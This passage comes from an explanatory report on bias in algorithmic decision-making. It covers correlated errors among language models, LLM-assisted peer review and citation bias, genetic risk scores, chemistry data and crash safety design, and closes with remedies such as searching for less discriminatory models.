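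This supports the view that a single vendor makes rejections more uniform, but the comparison has a serious weakness. Kline, Rose and Walters designed their applications to be about equally appealing, and Bommasani and colleagues treated two applications as coming from the same person if they shared a name and certain other details. Real applicants differ in ability, so human recruiters would often agree about them for good reasons. The pymetrics models may also have agreed partly because some applicants were poorly suited to all the jobs, but the researchers had no separate measure of ability to test this.

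There is better evidence that human bias varies between employers. In the original experiment, much of the discrimination came from a minority of companies, so an applicant could often find a fairer employer. If all employers use the same biased model, applicants lose that option, though sharing an unbiased model would make every employer fairer.

### Different language models, similar mistakes

Buying from different vendors may not make organisations' decisions independent. Bommasani and colleagues, citing *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and other work, warn that models from different companies can reject the same people, especially if the models share training data or a base model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors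 rose and fell together perfectly. Overlapping training text and similar later training may explain these correlations.

Copies of one model add even less independent judgment. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of *r* is:

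effective number = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.78 between their forecasting errors, three models from different companies would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. An employer that asks three chatbots to review each application may get little more than one independent opinion, if their hiring errors are as closely related.

These correlations don't all come from shared flaws. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the excess agreement between models can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline or a different set of models and questions. Suppose two models are each wrong on 50% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones, and their errors are independent within each level of difficulty. On a test with equal numbers of hard and easy questions, each model is wrong 30% of the time, so an analyst who ignores difficulty would expect both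 to be wrong on 9% of questions. They are both wrong on 13%, because both make more errors on the hard questions. In hiring, an investigator should likewise compare applicants with similar qualifications before blaming a shared model for their rejections.

That comparison requires records that track the same applicant across employers, and usually only a vendor has them. Pymetrics supplied its records voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from doing the same.

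## Applying the checks to AI that evaluates researchers

A scientist's career depends on whether others cite her papers, invite her to speak, accept her manuscripts and fund her proposals. Language models now help with all four. These decisions are still judgments of people, so the mechanisms found in hiring and lending should mostly recur. One difference is that the clearest bias in the evidence favors fame and institutional prestige, which the law doesn't protect as it does race or sex. Human scientists have the same bias, known as the Matthew effect, which gives people who are already well known more than their share of the credit.

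### How widely institutions use AI in 2026

Computer science conferences have gone furthest in using AI for peer review. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added one labeled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers (King and Worthington, 2026, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*). CHI 2027, a conference on human-computer interaction, is piloting AI tools in its review process (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*). ICML, a machine-learning conference, let authors decide whether their reviewers could use language models, and for 29% of its 23,918 main-track papers, authors insisted on reviewers who used none (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026*).

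Official policy doesn't reliably show whether reviewers use language models. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of the ICML reviewers under the ban said they had used one anyway (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the role of language models in scholarly peer review as growing but largely informal.

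The funder La Caixa uses language models to sort proposals and sends the lowest-scoring ones to human experts for a quick review, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). It is unclear how many other funders do something similar.

AI reviewing will probably become more common, because King and Worthington found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But an AI review can still favor famous authors, even if it is more thorough than a human one.

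### Citations and past verdicts as the label

Citations measure visibility as well as quality, so a model trained to predict them would learn to underrate good work that few people have seen. A general language model isn't explicitly trained to predict citations, but it learned from the citation choices in existing papers and tends to repeat them.

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the references from 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements. About 64% of the suggestions existed, and these had a median of 1,326 more citations than the references the human authors had chosen. The gap was still 1,257 when the researchers compared the real suggestions only with the references they replaced. This second comparison accounts for GPT-4's tendency to invent references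 where the humans cited obscure papers, which could explain part of the first gap. The result is amplification in the strict sense, with the human authors as the baseline.

The preference for highly cited papers also appears outside machine learning. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) reports it across scientific fields in 274,951 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers. These references also included fewer self-citations.

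Researchers also show favoritism when they cite, and AI might reduce it. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) masked citations in 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill them in. Between 7% and 10% of the human citations went to the papers' own authors or their direct collaborators, compared with 0.5% to 1.6% of the models' citations. But the models were given each paper's title and some of its text, without its authors' names, so they had little basis for favoring those authors or their collaborators. A writing assistant with access to its user's past papers might behave differently.

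*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which the gaps by sex, ethnicity and country were smaller in AI-suggested citations than in human citations, or even slightly corrected. Citation tools therefore seem to amplify the advantage of fame without similarly amplifying these gaps.

For grants, the usual label is a past panel's decision. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall (2026) had six open-weight models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils and compared the results with the original reviewers' and panel members' scores. The agreement seemed too weak for models to replace the final panel, though Thelwall suggests they could help identify the weakest proposals for early rejection. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) found that some models also favor particular topics in journal articles.

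Better agreement with expert scores would not prove that a model is fair. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* tests models against expert scores for Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold showed that reviewers for the council that awarded these fellowships rated women as less competent than equally productive men. A model that matched such scores would copy the bias, as the admissions program at St George's did. A funder should instead check whether men and women with the same model score have equally strong research records.

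### Which researchers the models know

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six open-weight models to recommend physicists, three times a day for a month. They checked the names against the American Physical Society's publication records. US-based scholars make up 30% of the authors in those records but more than half of the recommendations in every task. All six models recommended too few people with Asian names, the largest group in the records, and too many with white names. The share of women among the recommendations roughly matched their share in the records.

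The models did better where they had more text to learn from. Most were more accurate for condensed matter physics, with 86,000 authors in the records, than for physics education research, with about 1,000. Five of the six were also more accurate for senior than for early-career scientists. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested 22 models in a follow-up with the same main title, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, and found that factual accuracy fell when they asked for women only but stayed high when they asked for men only. These results are consistent with a shortage of training examples.

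Web search is one possible remedy for poor coverage. In the same follow-up, it made Gemini models' recommendations more accurate but reduced diversity and gender parity, possibly because search leads the models to people who are already prominent online.

Scholars who publish mostly in local journals, or in languages other than English, may be missing from both the audit's records and the model's training text. Barolo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the names they counted as invented may belong to real physicists who never published in an APS journal. A third study in the series, also titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*, notes that existing audits focus on English and a single discipline. The audits therefore give us less evidence about the scholars whom poor coverage should harm most.

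### Institution and reputation

In single-blind review, the reviewer knows who wrote the paper, while in double-blind review neither side knows the other's identity. Three experiments ran paired tests on AI reviewers. Howell and colleagues combined ten published papers with 40 invented names and four real universities, and collected 402,500 responses. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 600 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and described the author's reputation in words. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) changed the authors' affiliations on 165 ICLR submissions.

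| Experiment | Models | Change in the author | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howell and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | From Harvard or Stanford to a less prestigious university in the same state | 0.6% to 1.0% lower |
| Zhao and colleagues | Five, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | From little known to famous | 0.2 to 0.6 points higher in four models, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large | From an invented small institution to a top university | 0.05 to 0.06 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 10 |

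Alharbi concludes that affiliation made no difference. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the two models barely distinguished good papers from bad ones, and a model that barely responds to the paper may not respond much to the author either. Human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to the clear rejections and 6.8 to the clear acceptances, but the models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2 when they saw only the text. If a famous university affected the models' scores as much as a 0.3-point improvement in the paper on the human reviewers' scale, those scores would rise by less than 0.02 points. The models also missed 88% of the errors that Alharbi had planted.

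The positive results also have limits. Zhao and colleagues report an average reputation effect of 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another, though the set-up appears to be the same, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Of their five models, only GPT-5.6 Sol didn't fit the pattern. Howell and colleagues collected enough responses to measure precisely how GPT-4o-mini treats ten papers, but those papers all came from one leading journal and can't represent the weaker manuscripts that most editors see.

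Names alone had much less effect in the experiment by Howell and colleagues, where sex and race changed scores by 0.3% or less on average. Sex mattered more in combination with institution. Women's extra risk of a rejection recommendation, relative to men, was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

The researchers also had a related model write 8,000 imaginary CVs for the same names and universities. It gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women. Among real US faculty, the figures are 53.7% and 40.8%, so the gap in the CVs was 23.5 points, nearly twice the real gap of 13. The comparison is rough because the imaginary faculty worked at only four universities. The results also show that a strong association between gender and tenure in the CVs a model writes needn't produce an equally strong bias in its reviews.

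Whole-number ratings can hide a preference. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) compared ratings of the same papers under a senior researcher's profile and an undergraduate's. Most comparisons were ties, but when the ratings differed, they usually favored the senior researcher. Howell and colleagues describe demographic and prestige preferences that seem muted in the final ratings but reappear in the probabilities behind them. For example, a model can answer "6" for both authors while giving "8" a higher probability for the famous one.

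### Country and writing style

The direction of country bias depends on the model. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored requesters from the Global South, mainly those from low-income countries. Two small open-weight models favored the Global North. Every model approved each request when it arrived alone, so a test that didn't force a choice would have missed the bias. The study tested only requests for access, and a model that favors researchers from poorer countries in that setting may not rate their papers more highly.

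Writing style could be a less visible proxy. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers penalize cautious writing and give way to confident rebuttals that offer no evidence. If researchers from some countries or disciplines hedge more, their papers would lose points even in double-blind review. A conference could test this by having editors reword half the papers from each group to sound more confident, without changing their claims, and then comparing the scores.

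Removing names doesn't fully hide authorship from a model either. GPT-4o-mini recognized who wrote six of the ten papers that Howell and colleagues had stripped of names. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this.

### Comparing AI reviewers with human ones

Human reviewers respond to prestige too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomized trial at a leading economics journal, in which double-blind review significantly lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions. But *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers, social bias* found no evidence in three datasets that reviewers' treatment of authors depended on the sex, language or institutional prestige of authors and reviewers, though it found weak signs of regional bias. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) found no bias in borderline decisions at one venue, but its result doesn't rule out bias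 earlier in the process.

The closest comparison between people and models comes from Zhao and colleagues, who also analyzed the human ratings of 18,789 ICLR submissions. They separated papers posted online before review, whose authors a reviewer could look up, from papers that stayed anonymous, and ranked authors' institutions in ten tiers. Each step up raised the average rating by 0.050 points for anonymous papers and 0.071 for posted ones. Being identifiable therefore added 0.19 points (9 × 0.021) to the top tier's advantage over the bottom tier. This probably overestimates the effect of being identifiable, since authors who post early tend to come from more prestigious institutions anyway.

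The models' average effect of 0.18 to 0.32 points is about as large as the human reviewers' effect, or larger. This doesn't show amplification, because the prompt told the models that the famous author had over 100,000 citations, while the human reviewers had to find the author's name and might not have tried. A fair test would give people and models the same manuscripts with the same author lines.

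Even a small shift matters for papers near the cut-off, though reputation rarely changes the outcome for terrible or excellent ones. Among the posted papers, one step up in institutional rank raised the chance of reaching an average rating of 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points, but the chance of reaching 7 by only 0.3 points.

### Short lists favor the famous

When a model is asked for only a few names, the safest answer is usually someone well known. When Barolo and colleagues asked for the five most influential physicists, four of the six models named only men. One all-male list proves little, because if 14% of physicists are women, as in condensed matter physics, a random list of five will be all male 47% of the time (0.86⁵). But the models produced all-male lists consistently. The scientists they picked for the most selective requests also often ranked above the 78th percentile for publications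 and citations.

Some of that is what the user asked for, since influential people have more citations than average. The study compared the models with all APS authors, not with lists made by people, so it can't show that a human organizer would have done better. The harm is clearer when the user wants a competent speaker or reviewer, whether or not they are famous.

Suppose 1,000 organizers each need five speakers, and 200 scientists are equally suitable. If the organizers choose independently and at random, each scientist gets about 25 invitations. In a monoculture, where every organizer accepts the same model's list of five names, those five people get 1,000 invitations each and the other 195 get none. The five would then become better known, which could make the next model even more likely to name them.

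### Effects on real careers

None of these experiments on names, affiliations or recommendations affected a real researcher. The best evidence from actual decisions is a randomized trial at ICML 2026. Among papers whose authors accepted limited AI use in reviewing, the organizers randomly moved 10% (1,686 papers) to reviewers who were banned from using AI and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy. Agarwal and colleagues report near-zero effects on scores and decisions, although reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

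This is reassuring about the policy's average effect, but it doesn't settle whether AI use is fair. Reviewers who broke the ban made the two groups more alike, which would shrink any real difference. The average could also stay at zero if some authors gained what others lost. The trial tested only limited help for human reviewers, so a conference that let a model decide could get a different result.

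Howell and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI-assisted reviews raised scores and the chance of acceptance for borderline papers. At a conference where only some papers get such reviews, this effect would make acceptance depend partly on which reviewers an author gets. It would create a group disparity only if some groups get AI-assisted reviewers more often or benefit more from them. A conference could test for this by comparing the effect of the assigned policy across countries, institutions and career stages. A similar test for citation tools would give the tool to a random half of willing authors and compare whom the two halves cite in their published papers.

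## Applying the checks to AI used in discovery and design

Scientists and engineers also use AI to decide what to make and test. A model may predict which chemicals will form a crystal, who is likely to develop heart disease or how hard an airbag should inflate. Such a model can have statistical bias, a systematic error in its predictions, without discriminating against anyone. For example, if it underrates a class of molecules, chemists waste effort and miss discoveries. Statistical bias leads to discrimination when it harms some groups of people more than others. This can happen when the prediction is about a patient, or when one design has to protect people with different bodies.

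### Genetic risk scores built on European data

A polygenic risk score estimates a person's inherited risk of a disease by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects in genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which search the DNA of large numbers of people for variants linked to a disease or trait. In *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities*, Martin, Kanai and colleagues (2019) used effects estimated in Europeans to predict 17 body measurements and blood results. The predictions were less accurate than they were for other Europeans, by a factor of 1.6 for Hispanic or Latino Americans, 1.7 for South Asians, 2.5 for East Asians and 4.9 for Africans.

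The gap would arise even if every variant had the same effect in everyone. The variation a variant explains is proportional to 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*², where *p* is how common the variant is and *w* is its effect. If *p* is 30% in Europeans and 5% in Africans, the variant explains 4.4 times as much variation among Europeans (0.42*w*² compared with 0.095*w*²). A European study will readily find that variant but miss one that is common only in Africa.

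Proxies widen the gap because a GWAS often identifies a marker that people tend to inherit along with the variant that affects the trait, and the correlation between the two differs between populations. If the squared correlation is 0.9 in Europeans and 0.4 in Africans, the marker captures 90% of the variant's contribution in one group and 40% in the other. Adding more European participants would not fix this. When Martin and colleagues built scores from equal numbers of Japanese and British participants, predictions were consistently better with data from people of matching ancestry.

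The newest polygenic risk scores are still much more accurate for some ancestry groups than for others. *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index* (2026) presents a score built with data from five ancestry groups. It outperforms earlier scores, but it explains 9.88% of the variation in body mass index among people of European ancestry and 2.60% among people of African ancestry.

It is harder to say whether participation has improved. Martin and colleagues reported that about 79% of GWAS participants had European ancestry, compared with 16% of the world's population. *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 90.53% in mid-2025. Both figures can count the same person once for each study that uses their DNA, so heavy reuse of a few European collections could raise the share even if recruitment became more diverse. *The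 Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* counts studies instead. In its data, the proportion of studies in which more than a tenth of participants had non-European backgrounds rose from 23.2% before 2017 to 35.1% by the end of 2024.

Broad ancestry groups also hide differences within them. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* found that average accuracy fell steadily with genetic distance from the people in the training data. Among patients of European ancestry in Los Angeles, accuracy was 14% lower for the most distant tenth than for the closest tenth. But *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that distance predicts accuracy poorly for any one person, and that socioeconomic measures explain accuracy about as well as distance does. Both findings can be true if distance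 affects average accuracy but many other factors also affect accuracy for each person. Recruiting people of more ancestries may therefore not be enough if the new participants are all well off.

### When a genetic gap reaches patients

An inaccurate score harms people once a clinic acts on it. Pomales-Matos and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which scores for cardiovascular disease had an AUC of 0.77 for white Europeans and 0.66 for people of African ancestry. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and a clinic sets each group's cut-off so that it gives preventive treatment to 10% of the people who would have stayed healthy. The clinic would then treat 41% of the people who would otherwise develop the disease in the European group, but 24% in the African group. A doctor who took a low score as reassurance could leave some patients worse off than if they had no score.

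Pomales-Matos and colleagues also describe a study of real patients who had genetic testing for heart muscle diseases. Results were inconclusive for 39.8% of patients from underrepresented minorities and 24.6% of white patients. Laboratories commonly report an inconclusive result when they find a variant but have too few records to tell whether it is harmful. The tests also found a probable genetic cause less often in minority patients (18.4% compared with 29.0%), but this difference is weaker evidence of bias because the groups' diseases may have different causes.

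Martin and colleagues want researchers to collect and share more diverse data, and don't argue for abandoning the scores. More diverse data could help Europeans too. *A comprehensive overview of the biological foundations of ADHD* gives the example of mutations in the gene *PCSK9* that lower cholesterol. About 2% of African Americans have them, compared with fewer than 0.1% of European Americans. The discovery of these mutations led to a class of cholesterol drugs that doctors can prescribe to patients of any ancestry.

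### Chemists' habits as training data

In chemistry, past human choices can bias a model even when it learns from real outcomes. *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examines crystals made by combining metal oxides with organic molecules called amines. A public database held 5,010 such structures, made with 415 amines. The most popular 17% of amines (70 of them) appeared in 79% of the structures.

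The researchers also tested whether popular amines work better than others. They chose 55 amines that were all easy to buy and similar in price, and ran 548 reactions with randomly chosen acidity and quantities. At least one reaction produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%). Chance could explain that difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that chemists favored the popular amines because they work better.

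The researchers then trained models on two sets of reactions with the same amines and tested them on 110 new reactions, 41 of which succeeded:

| | Chemists' own choices | Random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions used for training | 467 | 370 |
| Test reactions predicted correctly | 69% | 79% |
| Successful reactions correctly predicted | 46% | 85% |

The test favored the second model somewhat, because the researchers had also chosen the test reactions at random. So did a further test, in which they ran 100 randomly generated reactions that only one of the models predicted would succeed. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not, and the model trained on chemists' choices did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20 compared with 12. For six other amines, only the model trained on random reactions made such predictions, and at least one reaction succeeded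 for each amine.

These records resemble a bank's loan files more than the admissions decisions at St George's, because the chemists' habits determined which outcomes anyone saw but not whether a crystal formed. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that the problem persists in reaction data and describes the preference for familiar conditions as rational. A chemist who needs one product this week has little reason to try an unpopular ingredient, even if the field would learn more from it.

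### Labels that are easier to get than the property wanted

The recorded yield of a reaction, meaning how much of the possible product it delivers, can partly reflect how much effort chemists spent improving it, even though it looks like an objective label. *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* notes that a widely used collection mixes small test reactions with larger ones whose conditions chemists had already optimized. Suppose one reaction yields 40% on the first attempt and 80% after a month of adjustments, while another yields 55% on the first attempt and nobody tries again. A model trained on the recorded yields of 80% and 55% will learn that the first reaction is better, although its higher yield partly reflects the month of adjustments. This is the same fault as label choice bias, except that the groups are reactions instead of people.

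Simulations supply labels even more easily, but choosing the highest-scoring candidates favors those the simulation overrates. As with the cleaners' recorded incomes at Quinn's bank, random error means a material that looks exceptionally strong is usually closer to average than it appears. Engineers will discover this when they make the material and test it until it breaks. They are less likely to notice an error that affects only some of a product's users, as can happen in car safety.

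### Designing for an average body

Early crash-test dummies represented a midsize man, and engineers scaled that design to make dummies of a small woman and a large man, according to *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. A design tuned to the midsize man can protect him well and other people badly, much as a single hiring cut-off can fit the majority and misjudge everyone else.

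Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive restraint design for a diverse population through machine learning*, measured how much the objective matters. They simulated 2,000 frontal crashes at 35 mph for each of two vehicles, varying the driver's sex, height and weight and seven settings of the seat belt, airbag and knee padding. They then used a model trained on the results to compare three designs. One minimized the risk for a midsize man. The other two minimized the average risk across all body types, one with the same settings for everyone and the other with settings adjusted to each driver. The table shows the predicted risk of injury to the head, chest or legs combined:

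| Settings | Sedan, all body types | Sedan, midsize man | SUV, all body types | SUV, midsize man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a midsize man | 25.4% | 2.6% | 9.8% | 2.6% |
| Best single compromise | 12.5% | 3.8% | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| Adjusted to each driver | 10.4% | 3.5% | 7.4% | 3.5% |

Every row uses the same simulations, so the label and data can't explain the differences. In the sedan, changing the objective from one body type to all of them halved the average risk but raised the midsize man's risk by 1.2 percentage points. Adjusting the settings to each driver reduced both risks slightly. The averages give each body type equal weight, however common it is, so the benefit across actual drivers could be smaller.

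The label is a more serious limitation. Sun and colleagues represented women by rescaling a model of a midsize man, and estimated women's chest and leg injuries by rescaling the man's injury risks. Their machine-learning model reproduced the simulated chest and head measurements for male sedan drivers almost perfectly, but this only shows that it agrees with the simulator. If women's bodies respond differently for reasons other than size, the best design in the simulation may not be the best in a real crash.

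Data from real crashes give some reason to suspect this. In January 2026 NHTSA reported that women's risk of a moderate or worse injury in frontal crashes was 46% higher than men's, and 128% higher for the foot and ankle. Height had no significant association with 86% of the injuries studied, so women's extra risk may not come mainly from being shorter. But women's risk was significantly higher in only 26% of the agency's 150 statistical models, and the gap in deaths fell from about 18% in older vehicles to 2.9% in those from 2015 to 2020.

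The gap in injuries goes back to decades of ordinary engineering, so this isn't evidence that AI caused them. But an AI design tool that relied on a simulator based on men would inherit the same problem. NHTSA has developed a dummy based on female bodies, the THOR-05F, but NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reports that new-car tests aren't expected to include it until 2027 or 2028. The dummy represents a very small woman, and the agency is still studying whether it also needs one of average female size.

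### Models that choose what to study next

A laboratory that lets a model pick its experiments can create a feedback loop like the one in lending. The two models that Jia and colleagues tested made different predictions for 23 of the 110 reactions. The model trained on chemists' choices predicted that all 23 would fail, but 16 succeeded. A laboratory that followed this model would never have run those 16 reactions, so their results would have been missing from the next version's training data.

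In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined on a much larger scale whether research was narrowing. Among 41.3 million natural science papers, they identified 310,957 that used AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations.

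To compare breadth, the researchers mapped papers as points, with similar papers close together. Samples of AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often, which suggests that many researchers work on the same topic without building on each other's work. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, but was almost unrelated to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact.

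This is good evidence that AI research clusters where data are abundant, but weaker evidence that AI has narrowed science, because AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total and the main comparison is between AI papers and other papers. Papers that share a method may also look similar in such a space even when their research questions differ. The career benefits persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

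Two newer studies found no general narrowing after chatbots became common. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics stayed steady in physics and mathematics. It shrank in computer science, but it had started shrinking well before 2022. An apparent drop in biomedicine came largely from standard wording, such as license notices, that made papers look alike.

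*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found signs that research interests broadened among 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025. AI may not be the cause, because the scientists whose writing showed the most signs of AI use already had broader interests before 2023.

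The three studies are compatible, because a specialized model needs a large dataset while a chatbot can help a scientist read up on an unfamiliar field. None of them looks separately at AI agents that plan and run research themselves, so they can't show whether such agents widen or narrow the search.

### What a laboratory can do that a bank cannot

Chemists can often check a doubtful prediction by running the reaction, whereas a bank can't learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. Jia and colleagues exposed both the chemists' habits and the model's mistakes by running reactions, so they didn't have to guess at missing outcomes.

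Random sampling is also much easier to justify. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random, but chemists can choose ingredients at random because ingredients have no right to equal consideration. Jia and colleagues recommend listing all the options, removing those that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and choosing at random from the rest. Because molecules have no protected traits, a chemist can also use any input that improves the prediction, or train a separate model for each class of molecule, without raising a question of discrimination.

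These safeguards fail when tests are expensive or slow. A crash test destroys a car, and checking a heart-disease score can take years of follow-up. Even automated chemistry experiments aren't a random sample. The 66,000 experiments in *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* (2026) were mainly reactions that had already failed for the chemist who submitted them, and the laboratory chose which ingredients to try partly by cost.

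Unpublished failures cause a different problem by making reactions look more successful than they are. Suppose chemists try 1,000 reactions and 400 work, but they publish 380 successes and only 20 failures. The published success rate is 95%, while the true rate is 40%. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* (2026) warns that models trained on such records make confident but wrong predictions about unfamiliar molecules, and that the usual uncertainty estimates don't show which predictions to distrust.

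Researchers sometimes know the remedy, but the benefits still go mainly to groups they have already studied. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) reports that European genetic studies of smoking are about 22 times as large as African ones. Navoly warns in *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics* that US cuts to research on diversity could hold back the work needed to close such gaps. Recruiting people takes money, time and their trust, whereas a laboratory can order and test a neglected chemical in the same week.

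| Mechanism | What carries over | What does not | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Predictions are worse for groups missing from the data | Chemists can often fill a gap by running more experiments | Strong for genetic scores, across many traits |
| Past human choices | Habits determine which outcomes anyone records | Random experiments can reveal what people overlooked | Good for one family of crystals, thinner elsewhere |
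| Label | Yields and simulated injuries partly measure something else | A physical test can often expose the error | Clear flaws, but their effect on decisions is rarely measured |
| Proxy input | Genetic markers work less well in other ancestries | A proxy for a molecule's properties raises no question of discrimination | Strong for genetics |
| Objective | A design tuned to one body can fail others | Some products can adjust to each user | Moderate: simulations show the effect, and real injury gaps predate AI |
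| Feedback | Nobody tests what the model expects to fail | Random experiments can break the loop | Limited: one set of laboratory tests, with no long-term study |
| Narrowing of topics | AI research clusters where data are plentiful | Clustering need not harm a protected group | Good for clustering, mixed for science as a whole |

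## Correcting a system and testing the correction

A correction has to match the fault. A new label removed most of the excess illness among Impact Pro's Black patients, but a new label would do nothing about loan officers who overrule refusals for only one group. The main remedies differ in what they cost and in what they can fix:

| Remedy | Fault it can fix | Main cost | Fault it leaves in place |
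|---|---|---|---|
| Change the label | The label measures risk or need differently for each group | New outcome data and retraining | Staff who apply the output unequally |
| Collect or remeasure data | Too few records, or inaccurate ones | Time and money, including some bad loans or poor hires | A wrong label, which every new record repeats |
| Reweight the records | A false link between group and label | More errors for at least one group | Poor measurement, or a change in who applies |
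| Constrain training | A rule that suits only the majority | Some accuracy, and a need for data on group membership | A wrong label, and gaps on any measure left out |
| Move the cut-off | Too many or too few flags | Fewer errors of one kind and more of the other | A score that ranks people in the wrong order |
| Change the human procedure | Selective overrides and unequal appeals | Staff time | Bias in which cases reach staff at all |
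| Stop using the system | Every fault in the model | Whatever the model did well | The faults of the process that replaces it |

Constraining training means adding the disparity to the quantity that training minimizes, for example error + λ × disparity. A larger λ gives a smaller disparity and usually more errors. If an organization tries several remedies, it should measure the disparity after each one, or it won't know which worked.

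### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Some disparities cost almost nothing to remove, because many different models can predict equally well. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 400 in each group would repay. A bank has trained two models:

| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused | 20 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
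| Defaulters approved | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 72% | 76% | 76% |

Each model rejects 70 good borrowers and approves 30 defaulters, so the bank has no financial reason to prefer either. But the second model eliminates the first's 8-point gap in approvals. This makes it a less discriminatory algorithm, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with less disparity. A claimant who could produce such a model would have the alternative practice needed at the third step of the US disparate-impact test.

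Developers can often find less discriminatory models by retraining, because training involves random choices, such as which records to learn from. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues trained thousands of models on each of several public datasets about income, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%.

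Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule to answer the objection that a search like this could go on forever. A developer stops when the expected reduction in the gap from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. If the developer has trained *t* models in the same way, the chance that the next one has a smaller gap than all of them is about 1/(*t* + 1), and the most it can do is close the remaining gap. With 60 models and a best gap of 6 points, the expected reduction is therefore at most about 0.1 points (6/61). Hays and colleagues use a more cautious estimate of that chance, which lets a company show a court that further searching would probably achieve little.

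In the tests, each model added after about the 60th reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train. A real lender's models would cost far more, and they would probably vary less because they would be trained on much more data.

A model may have a small gap in one sample by luck. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, therefore chose the model with the smallest gap among 100 models tested on one set of people, then measured its gap on another set. On a large income dataset, the gap was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the 100 models' average, depending on the type of model. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression became less useful. On a small German credit dataset with little disparity to begin with, the search produced no reliable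 improvement.

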